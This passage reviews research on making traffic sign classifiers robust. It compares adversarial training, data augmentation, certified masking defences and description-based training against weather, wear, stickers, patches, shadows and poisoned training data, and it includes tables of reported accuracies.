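In the text of the thesis, the ordinary and PGD networks score around 50%, and learned brightness adds 10 to 20 points. The scores in its table are higher, at 65.0% for ordinary training, 67.6% for PGD and 74.8% to 82.0% for the versions with learned brightness. The table's gain over ordinary training is 10 to 17 points, which is consistent with the text.

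In the 2020 paper, PGD training scored 34.7% on the same shift from dark to bright, nearly six points below ordinary training. Gradient search beat random draws and worst-of-k in that paper but did worst of the three in the thesis. Learned brightness helped in both versions, but the best way to choose the code and the effect of PGD training differed between them. Someone building a classifier for dim roads should compare the search methods on their own images.

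A brightness model learned on GTSRB also helped with darkness on CURE-TSR signs. Robey and colleagues used it to train a classifier on daylight images and then tested the classifier on darkened ones. Ordinary training scored 47.6% and PGD training 43.6%, while random draws reached 72.4% and worst-of-k 73.0%. For overexposed signs, which leave a brightness model less detail to work with, the thesis reports almost no gain from random draws or worst-of-k. Ordinary training scored 66.0% and random draws 66.4%. Only gradient search clearly improved accuracy, to 72.8%.

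Bad conditions also occur together, as when snow falls at dusk. Two variation models can be applied in sequence, with the second altering the first's output. Robey and colleagues tried this on house numbers, where training images were dark or had low contrast and test images were both bright and high in contrast. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.2%. On photographs with both fog and low contrast, it rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, a large gain that still left the classifier poor. They did not try the method on traffic signs.

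### Why pixel attacks help with blur but not with fog

Spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image, may explain the mixed results for PGD training. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns form broad shapes and gradual shading, and high-frequency patterns add fine texture and sharp edges.

Adversarial training pushes a network to ignore faint, fine patterns and rely on broad, strong ones, because a small attack can reverse the faint patterns but not the strong ones. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 100, 110, 100 and 110 has a constant level of 105 and a fine pattern that alternates by 5 either way. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 can turn the row into 108, 102, 108 and 102, which reverses the fine pattern and leaves the level alone. The same attack cannot reverse a difference of 100 between a symbol and its background.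 Blur does less harm after adversarial training, because it mainly removes detail that the network has stopped using. Fog and low contrast, however, change the broad patterns, which the network now depends on more heavily.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each corruption *C*, they measured the share of the change that lies in the high frequencies:

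*share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²*

*H* keeps only the high-frequency part of the difference between the corrupted and the original image. Adversarial training tended to raise accuracy when high frequencies made up a large share of that difference and lower it when they made up a small share. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

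The table gives the researchers' results for conditions like those on the road, averaged over five severity levels. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment so that the altered training images would not match the test conditions.

| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 87.25% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 78.34% |
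| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 88.40% |
| Motion blur | 80.79% | 80.45% | 84.91% |
| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | 89.39% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 96.35% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 95.26% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 94.63% |

Adversarial training added 15 points of accuracy under shot noise, the grain typical of dim photographs, and 9 under Gaussian blur. It did not improve accuracy under motion blur, which matters more on a moving car. AutoAugment did better than adversarial training in every row except shot noise.

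Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 points in fog, eight under brightness changes and five under contrast changes. It also lowered clean accuracy by nine points, so the brightness and contrast losses may only reflect a general decline. The fog loss is clearly larger. PGD training on GTSRB lowers clean accuracy by only about one point, so traffic sign classifiers may avoid much of this decline, though the particular weakness in fog could remain.

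One of Yin and colleagues' own experiments shows that frequency is not the whole explanation. When they trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. It should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies.

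Contrast may be a more useful way to think about fog on signs. A simple model of fog is

*x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · A*

where *t* is the share of the sign's light that reaches the camera and *A* is the brightness of the fog. With *t* = 0.1, a difference of 128 between a symbol and its background shrinks to about 13. That is less than twice a budget of 8, so a network trained at that budget has good reason to disregard it. A network trained with a budget of 1 need only disregard differences of up to 2. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that a smaller budget should do less harm in bad weather.

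### Smaller budgets

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that whether adversarial training improves accuracy on damaged images depends on the perturbation budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Average accuracy on the damaged images was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. The smaller budget lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3% and reduced the calibration error on damaged images from 16.6% to 10.8%.

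The choice of budget helps explain why researchers had disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on damaged ImageNet photographs, especially in fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used published robust networks without adjusting the budget. The budget does not fully explain the disagreement, because the adversarially trained network in Yin and colleagues' comparison still gained almost four points on average. That network was much wider, which probably helped it cope better with a demanding attack.

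Accuracy still fell in fog and low contrast for all the methods that Kireev and colleagues compared in detail, including adversarial training with a small perturbation budget. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training raised average accuracy on damaged images only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and calibration became slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best adversarially trained network, although this test favours noise because some of the damage consists of noise.

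Kireev and colleagues provide some evidence for combining the methods. They developed a version of adversarial training that measures the size of an attack by how much it changes the network's internal values, which tracks visible differences better than pixel values do. Adding it to AugMix, or to one of three other augmentation methods, gave higher accuracy on damaged images than the augmentation alone. The two methods' gains therefore add up to some extent on photographs, at least when the attack is mild.

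For traffic signs, no single training budget would suit both bad weather and attacks if the best budget is 1 for rain and blur and 8 or more for attacks. In Wu and colleagues' LISA experiment, training at a budget of 4 gave much less protection against an attack of 8 than training at 8 did, and a budget of 1 would presumably protect even less. Augmentation could handle the weather while adversarial training at a larger budget handles the attacks, which is the main practical reason to use both. No one appears to have compared these budgets on signs in bad weather. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used only 8/255, so their result in heavy rain does not show that milder PGD training would also fail.

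### Damaged signs

Unlike snow, wear stays on a sign until someone replaces it. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an attack called AdvWT that imitates wear, then used the attack as training data. A generative network learned what damage looks like from 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. As with learned snow and rain, a code controls what the network adds to a clean sign, in this case rust, cracks, fading, peeling paint or dirt.

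The attack searches for a code that misleads the classifier:

1. It draws a random damage code and applies it to the sign.
2. It draws 30 variations of that code, at first within 10% of each of its values.
3. It runs all 30 damaged images through the classifier and stops if the classifier misreads one of them.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the code that most reduced the classifier's confidence, widens the range and repeats the search.

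The range grows in 15 steps, up to 150% of each value. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients. It resembles worst-of-k, except that each round starts from the best result of the previous round.

Irshad and colleagues tested it on two small datasets. One, which they call Hybrid, has 2,199 training and 604 test images in 14 classes. The other has 1,504 training and 309 test images in ten classes, all high-quality images selected from GTSRB. They then applied the simulated damage to half of the training images and retrained a ResNet-18. Their description suggests that they computed the damage only once, before retraining, whereas adversarial training normally recomputes it against the current network during training.

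| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvWT |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, ordinary | 96.5% | 4.6% |
| Hybrid, with simulated damage | 98.0% | 50.7% |
| GTSRB selection, ordinary | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| GTSRB selection, with simulated damage | 99.6% | 36.4% |

Training on the damage raised accuracy under attack by 46 and 35 points on the two datasets without lowering clean accuracy. The retrained network classified about nine more clean Hybrid images correctly. The attack still succeeded on half of the Hybrid signs and nearly two thirds of the GTSRB ones. Computing new damage throughout training might help, since the retrained network has different weaknesses from the one the original damage targeted.

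Accuracy under attack also depends on whether a person could still read the damaged signs. Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate the images' realism from 1 to 5. Signs with simulated damage averaged 3.66 and real signs 4.17, while signs with simulated shadows and laser beams scored much lower. These ratings don't measure legibility, since a sign can look realistic and still be too worn to read. The researchers set the maximum damage at the level where about 98% of attacks succeeded, rather than at a limit of legibility. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be on signs that no classifier should be expected to read.

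The most useful test for ordinary driving used photographs of signs with real damage. A network trained without augmentation classified 90.1% of them correctly, compared with 93.4% for one trained with common corruptions of random type and severity, such as blur, fog and noise, and 95.4% for one trained with damage simulated by AdvWT. In both augmented versions, each training image had a 50% chance of being altered. Simulated damage cut the error rate from 9.9% to 4.6%, and common corruptions achieved more than half of that improvement.

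This is rare evidence that images chosen to mislead a sign classifier can also help it with a natural problem. But the comparison didn't include a network trained on random damage codes, so it can't show whether searching for the worst damage helped more than training on realistic damage alone. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues made that comparison for snow and found almost no difference. As with learned weather, the generative network was also trained on photographs of damaged signs that the other two classifiers never used in training. Irshad and colleagues don't give the number of photographs in the test either, so the two-point lead over common corruptions could come from a few signs.

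## Whether protection carries over to other attacks

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attack used in training, but a real attacker can use a different one. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well protection carries over to other attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with each network trained against one type of attack, then tested every network against 32 attacks of five types and various sizes.

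Elastic distortion, which bends an image as if it were printed on rubber, was the clearest case of harm. Training on strong elastic distortion generally raised accuracy under that distortion but lowered it under all the other attacks.

Three of the other attack types limit pixel changes by the pixel budget, the sum of all the changes (L1), and the sum of their squares (L2). Networks trained on the L2 attack were slightly less accurate under pixel-budget attacks than networks trained on pixel-budget attacks, but more accurate under everything else. This may be because an L2 attack can concentrate its changes on a few values. Changing all 3,072 values of a small sign image by 8 gives the same sum of squares as changing 12 values by 128, so L2 training can include strong local changes that a pixel budget of 8 rules out.

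### Protection against unforeseen attacks

In a follow-up, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added attacks that search for the most harmful simulated fog, snow or striped texture. They scored each network against each attack with

*score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)*

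A network that averages 30% under simulated snow scores 50 if networks trained on that attack average 60%. The table shows how the training budget affected the scores. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that the networks were not trained on: L1, elastic distortion, fog, snow, striped texture and changes to the image's JPEG compression data.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score, pixel-budget attack | Average score, six other attacks |
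|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Pixel-level adversarial training also protected against other attacks, and even the largest budget gave more protection than no adversarial training. But raising the budget from 8 to 16 improved protection against pixel attacks while weakening it against the others. Someone who tested only with PGD, a pixel attack, would have chosen the larger budget without seeing this decline.

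Training on the L2 attack raised the average to 50.7, with large gains against every attack except fog. Training on both L2 and pixel-budget attacks took twice as much computation and reached only 50.9.

AugMix, which uses no adversarial examples, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's fog score rose from 15.8 to 28.6, and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Augmentation helped against fog, the one attack that L2 training did little to protect against, which is a reason to try the two together. Kang and colleagues did not report results for a network trained with both.

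These results come from photographs, as do those of Sehwag and colleagues, who found little transfer between groups of simulated conditions. Experiments on signs show more directly whether protection carries over to stickers, patches and shadows.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

Wu and colleagues tested their LISA networks against a digital version of the stop-sign stickers. They used the same arrangement of small rectangles as the original sticker study, but counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. They computed the stickers separately for each network.

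PGD training gave limited protection against stickers. Under the strongest attack, which used 1,000 steps, the ordinary network classified 25% of the stop signs correctly, and the network trained at a budget of 16 classified 42.5% correctly. PGD training covers small changes to all pixels, while a sticker makes large changes to a few.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained on adversarial rectangles, which can take any position and almost any colours:

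*min over θ of E [ max over r and δ of L(f(x with rectangle r filled by δ; θ), y) ]*

Here *r* is the rectangle's position and *δ* its contents. The rectangles measured 7 by 7 or 10 by 5 pixels, about 5% of a 32 by 32 image. For each training image, the program

1. places a plain grey rectangle at every second pixel across and down, and keeps the position with the highest loss;
2. runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position, leaving the rest of the image alone;
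3. updates the weights on the altered image with its correct label.

Separating the first two steps saves most of the computation. There are up to 256 positions, so running 30 PGD steps at each would take up to 7,680 forward and backward passes per image. The grey rectangle needs only one forward pass per position. But the worst place for a grey rectangle may not be the worst place for a patterned one.

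A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, sums its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the highest sums. The table compares both versions with other training methods. The patch attack places the same pattern at random in every image to make the network return a chosen label.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Stickers | Patch over 5% of image | Patch over 10% | Patch over 20% |
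|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 25% | 75.87% | 58.62% | 33.10% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 96.95% | 42.5% | 86.93% | 70.21% | 51.13% |
| Random noise | 98.22% | 62.5% | 82.24% | 66.78% | 40.37% |
| Rectangles 7 × 7, full search, 30 steps | 92.51% | 90.5% | 89.02% | 82.93% | 66.90% |
| Rectangles 7 × 7, faster search, 30 steps | 95.82% | 84% | 90.68% | 88.41% | 72.30% |
| Rectangles 10 × 5, full search, 50 steps | 95.87% | 73.5% | 93.90% | 90.42% | 67.77% |

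Rectangle training gave by far the best protection against stickers, although the stickers differed in shape and layout from the training rectangles. It also remained effective against patches four times the size of those rectangles. Wu and colleagues report that it helped against other shapes, including a large triangle and a heart.

The 90.5% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Wu and colleagues tested 16 versions of rectangle training on the same 40 stop signs, and accuracy under the strongest attack ranged from 71% to 90.5%. More PGD steps did not consistently help, so the best version may have scored highest by chance. Even the weakest version did better than PGD training and random noise.

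The best version also depended on the attack. The network that scored 90.5% against stickers scored 82.93% against patches covering 10% of the image. The network that did best against those patches scored 90.42% on them but only 73.5% against stickers. A developer who cares about both attacks would probably prefer the faster search with 7 by 7 rectangles, which did reasonably well against each.

Clean accuracy fell much more than with pixel-level training. The version that did best against stickers made about 86 errors on the 1,148 clean validation images, while the ordinary network made 15. It still recognized all 40 unaltered stop signs, so a test on stop signs alone would not have shown this loss.

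Randomized smoothing, the random noise method in the table, did better than PGD training against stickers but worse against patches of every size listed. It adds random noise to the training images. In use, the network classifies 1,000 noisy copies of each sign image and returns the most common answer.

### Transfer in the other direction

Rectangle training gave only partial protection against pixel attacks. Under PGD with a budget of 8, the best of four rectangle-trained networks scored 46.86%, compared with 24.65% for the ordinary network. The network trained on pixel attacks at a budget of 16 scored 86.76%. When the attack budget rose to 16, the rectangle-trained networks scored at most 7.84%.

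Results were more extreme on faces, where rectangle training gave no protection against pixel attacks with a budget of 8, and pixel-level training made small patches more harmful. A patch covering 5% of a face cut accuracy to 80.69% for the ordinary network and to 48.26% for the network trained on pixel attacks with a budget of 16. On signs, the same training raised accuracy under a patch of that size by 11 points, so training against one attack can strengthen a network against another on one kind of image and weaken it on a different kind.

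A classifier that must resist both stickers and pixel changes evidently needs to be trained on both. Wu and colleagues did not train such a network, so the resulting loss in clean accuracy is unknown. Rectangle training alone lowered clean accuracy by three to six points in the versions shown here.

### Random patches and adversarial ones

Covering part of a training image with random colours is a common form of data augmentation and takes far less computation than searching for a harmful patch. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) compared the two methods on GTSRB. A small ResNet-20 was trained on 35,600 images and tested on 1,273, with 8-by-8-pixel patches covering 6.25% of each image.

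In the most thorough version of their attack, PGD adjusts the colours inside the patch. After each step, the program tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The test combined 33 attempts per image and counted a sign as correctly classified only if every attempt failed. The table shows their error rates as accuracies.

| Patches in training | Clean accuracy | Attack at one fixed position | Attack that also searches for a position |
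|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
| Random colours, random position | 98.0% | 93.3% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial colours, fixed position | 97.9% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial colours, random position | 97.9% | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial colours, position improved by search | 97.6% | 96.9% | 89.6% |

Training with random patches raised accuracy under the full attack by 19 points. Making the colours adversarial while keeping the positions random added another 63 points, and searching for a harmful position added six more. Most of the protection therefore came from the adversarial search rather than from exposing the network to covered signs.

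Training a network against a patch in one fixed position gave almost no protection against patches placed elsewhere. The network scored 97.0% with the patch in that position and 6.1% when the attacker could move it, so testing only the training position would have greatly overstated its protection.

The successful networks did not lose clean accuracy, unlike those of Wu and colleagues. Rao and colleagues left half of each batch without patches and kept every patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels, where it could cover the symbol and make the sign unreadable. Either choice may explain the difference, or the different networks and datasets may. Keeping patches out of the center also limits the result, because a real sticker can go there.

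Searching for a position takes extra forward passes, but a simple search was worth the computation. Trying one random direction at each step, instead of all four, produced the best network in the table. When Rao and colleagues gave each training method 50 forward passes per attack, this search scored 89.6%, compared with 80.0% for random positions and 76.8% for trying all four directions.

All of these networks also trained on randomly cropped images with normalized contrast. The experiment therefore combines adversarial training with mild augmentation, but it doesn't include blur, darkness or oblique views, or compare networks trained with and without the crops.

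### Masks that come with a proof

Unlike the accuracies above, certified accuracy does not depend on how well the attacker searches, because it counts only images for which a proof rules out every successful attack of a stated kind. PatchCleanser is a certified defence against patch attacks that works with any classifier. It covers different parts of the image and compares the classifier's predictions.

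Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to GTSRB. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, they used 36 square masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart. Wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence works as follows:

1. The network classifies the sign 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, the defence returns that answer.
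2. If they differ, the defence takes each mask whose answer is in the minority and adds every other mask to it in turn.
3. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

The proof requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If someone then adds a patch, the mask that covers it gives the correct label, both alone and with any second mask. A mask that gives a wrong label cannot give the same label with every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

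With ordinary training, the proof worked on almost no signs, because one wrong answer among the 666 prevents it. In a small network, a mask at the edge of the image caused an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59% because it hid the digits or symbol.

Mask-aware training covers every training image with a random pair of the defence's own masks. Half of the time, one of the two comes from the central part of the grid. The training also varies the brightness by up to 30%. This is data augmentation because it never searches for the most harmful masks.

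| Network and training | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with defence | Certified accuracy | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

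Mask-aware training raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy by 55 points and lowered its undefended clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Neither mask-aware training nor the masking defence was reliable alone. The defence slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs when the network had ordinary training, and mask-aware training without the defence made the small network more vulnerable to patches.

An overall certified accuracy of 60% may hide a serious lack of protection for speed limit signs. These signs make up 651 of the 2,000 test images, and none had a proof when the small network was trained in the ordinary way. The other signs make up 67% of the test set, so a network could reach 60% without certifying a single speed limit sign. Saxena and colleagues give no separate figure for speed limit signs after mask-aware training.

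They trained each network only once and used digital patches covering 2.4% of the image. They computed the patches against the undefended network, so an attacker who targeted the masking defence might reduce the 85.7%, though not below the certified figure. A larger patch would need larger masks, which hide more of the symbol. Classifying one sign can take up to 666 passes through the network. The proof doesn't cover changes spread over the whole image or shadows larger than a mask.

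### Shadows

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) digitally simulated a shadow by lowering the lightness inside a triangle, and searched for the triangle that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct sign. Ordinary networks classified 1.73% of LISA signs and 9.53% of GTSRB signs correctly under this attack.

Zhong and colleagues added one random shadow to each training image in every pass through the data, because searching for a harmful shadow for every image would have taken too long. Accuracy under attack rose to 40.93% on LISA and 25.57% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points on both. Successful attacks also needed more attempts, on average 465 instead of 127 for GTSRB.

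This improvement takes little computation, but Nookula and Ditzler call the resulting robustness "rather low" and propose a dedicated defence. A natural next step would be to train on the worst of ten random shadows. For rotations and shifts, training on the worst of several random transformations protected much better against a thorough search than training on random draws. This would also take far less computation than the full shadow search.

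General augmentation may make a classifier less accurate under other attacks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* compares its method, LAMDA, with nine other defences, including augmentation with Gaussian blur and noise. On GTSRB, that augmentation lowered accuracy under shadow attacks by 12.6 to 23.3 points across four network designs. On LISA, it changed accuracy by less than a point for three of the designs and lowered it by 23.2 points for the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

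The drop in shadow accuracy may be partly because blur and noise affect fine detail, while a shadow changes brightness over a broad area. It can't be due only to blur and noise, because dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and leaves the images alone, also lowered shadow accuracy on GTSRB, by 6.9 to 20.2 points. So did label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. Something else about these training runs may have contributed. Augmentation with random shadows, which resemble the attack, did help in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues.

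### Written descriptions as a defence

LAMDA uses no attacked images and no simulated shadows. Before training, a model that handles both images and text describes the signs in each class, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder turns these descriptions and the class names into lists of numbers. The sign classifier then trains with three losses:

*L = L(classification) + λ · L(description) + μ · L(name)*

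The second term pulls the network's internal representation of a sign towards the description of its class. The third uses softer labels, which assign some probability to classes with similar names. Both terms had a weight of 1 in the main experiments. The classifier doesn't need the text encoder after training, so it runs as fast as before.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on GTSRB. The light attack imitates effects such as sunlight, headlights and reflections.

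| Training | Clean | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.01% | 75.77% | 61.38% | 50.43% |
| Gaussian blur and noise | 92.78% | 68.65% | 48.77% | 44.36% |
| LAMDA | 99.99% | 79.41% | 73.88% | 54.78% |

LAMDA raised accuracy under all three attacks, for all four network designs, on both GTSRB and LISA. The largest gain on LISA was 13.2 points, under the light attack. The two added losses worked better together than separately. Under the shadow attack on GTSRB, the description loss alone raised accuracy by 3.0 points, the name loss alone by 4.9, and both together by 12.5.

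The content of the descriptions seems to matter. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text, shadow accuracy fell 6.4 points below that of the ordinary network. Descriptions of outline, colour and symbol may help the network use features that remain visible under a shadow.

These tests are much easier than those of Zhong and colleagues because the attacks were computed against networks other than the one being tested. The ordinary ResNet-18 scored 61.38% under such shadows, while Zhong and colleagues' GTSRB network scored 9.53% under shadows computed against it. LAMDA's gains might shrink or disappear against an attacker with access to the trained classifier.

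Network design may matter as well as training. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested shadows, small patches of light and simulated obstructions on GTSRB and another sign dataset. Networks with a spatial transformer, which straightens the image before classifying it, resisted best, especially when the attack changed the lighting. Similarly, the printed stickers tested by Pavlitska and colleagues never produced the attacker's label on such a network trained on LISA. It is unclear why straightening an image would help against a change in lighting, so other features of these networks may be responsible.

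### Poisoned training images

In the one poisoning experiment on signs that compares the two methods, augmentation did better than adversarial training. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a faint pattern to every training image, using the same pattern for all signs of a class. The patterns make the training images easier to classify, so the network learns the patterns instead of the signs and fails on clean images. This differs from poisoning with a coloured square, where the classifier works normally until the square appears.

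A ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB images poisoned with patterns of up to 16/255 scored 10.6% on clean images, compared with 99.90% after training on clean data. Hapuarachchi and colleagues then altered the poisoned images by turning them grey, changing their brightness and hue, or inverting their colours. They kept adding altered copies of the dataset until accuracy on clean images was high enough.

| Largest change in the pattern | Ordinary training | With augmentation | With adversarial training |
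|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 10.6% | 96.05% | 91.52% |
| 8/255 | 22.38% | 99.59% | 98.87% |
| 4/255 | 52.10% | 99.86% | 98.93% |

Grey images alone were enough to protect against the two weaker versions of the attack. Averaging the colour channels removes much of a pattern that raises red and lowers blue, but usually leaves a sign's outline and symbol visible. Results on Chinese signs were similar, with augmentation two to three points ahead of adversarial training.

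The comparison is slightly biased in favour of augmentation. Adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout, half the size of the strongest pattern, and a larger budget might have worked better. The augmented network could also train on up to three altered copies of each image.

A more basic weakness of the attack is that accuracy rose above 90% without any defence when Hapuarachchi and colleagues left just 5% of the training images clean. Their defence needs clean images to decide when to stop adding copies, and they had 7,842, a fifth of the data. Adding some of those to the training set might have solved most of the problem.

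Of the augmentations, only the change in brightness simulated driving conditions. Rebuffi and colleagues found that inverting colours lowered robust accuracy in adversarial training on photographs, so the augmentations that remove poison may not suit a classifier that must also resist PGD. The poison-removal study did not include attacks on the repaired networks or combine augmentation with adversarial training.

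### Training methods and attacks compared

Each cell in the table below shows accuracy with ordinary training, followed by accuracy with the method in that row. An empty cell means the studies discussed here give no comparable figure. The studies used different networks, data and attack strengths, so accuracy with ordinary training varies, and the gains in different rows are not directly comparable.

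The patches cover 10% of the image in the LISA rows, 6.25% in the rows from Rao and colleagues, and 2.4% in the mask-aware row. The adversarial rectangle row uses the best version for each attack. The mask-aware row includes the masking defence. In the row for PGD with augmentation, the first figure already includes the augmentation.

| Training | Data and source | Pixel changes, budget 8 | Stickers | Patches | Shadows | Light | Poisoned training images |
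|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 16 | LISA, Wu and colleagues | 24.65% → 86.76% | 25% → 42.5% | 58.62% → 70.21% | | | |
| PGD, budget 8 | GTSRB, Hapuarachchi and colleagues | | | | | | 10.6% → 91.52% |
| PGD with rotated, shifted and skewed signs | GTSRB, Chen and colleagues | 21.05% → 83.24% | | | | | |
| Random noise in training and use | LISA, Wu and colleagues | | 25% → 62.5% | 58.62% → 66.78% | | | |
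| Adversarial rectangles | LISA, Wu and colleagues | 24.65% → 46.86% | 25% → 90.5% | 58.62% → 90.42% | | | |
| Adversarial patches | GTSRB, Rao and colleagues | | | 1.2% → 89.6% | | | |
| Random patches | GTSRB, Rao and colleagues | | | 1.2% → 20.1% | | | |
| Mask-aware training | GTSRB, Saxena and colleagues | | | 76.6% → 85.7% | | | |
| Random shadows | GTSRB, Zhong and colleagues | | | | 9.53% → 25.57% | | |
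| Gaussian blur and noise | GTSRB, LAMDA paper | | 50.43% → 44.36% | | 61.38% → 48.77% | 75.77% → 68.65% | |
| LAMDA | GTSRB, LAMDA paper | | 50.43% → 54.78% | | 61.38% → 73.88% | 75.77% → 79.41% | |
| Grey, recoloured and inverted images | GTSRB, Hapuarachchi and colleagues | | | | | | 10.6% → 96.05% |
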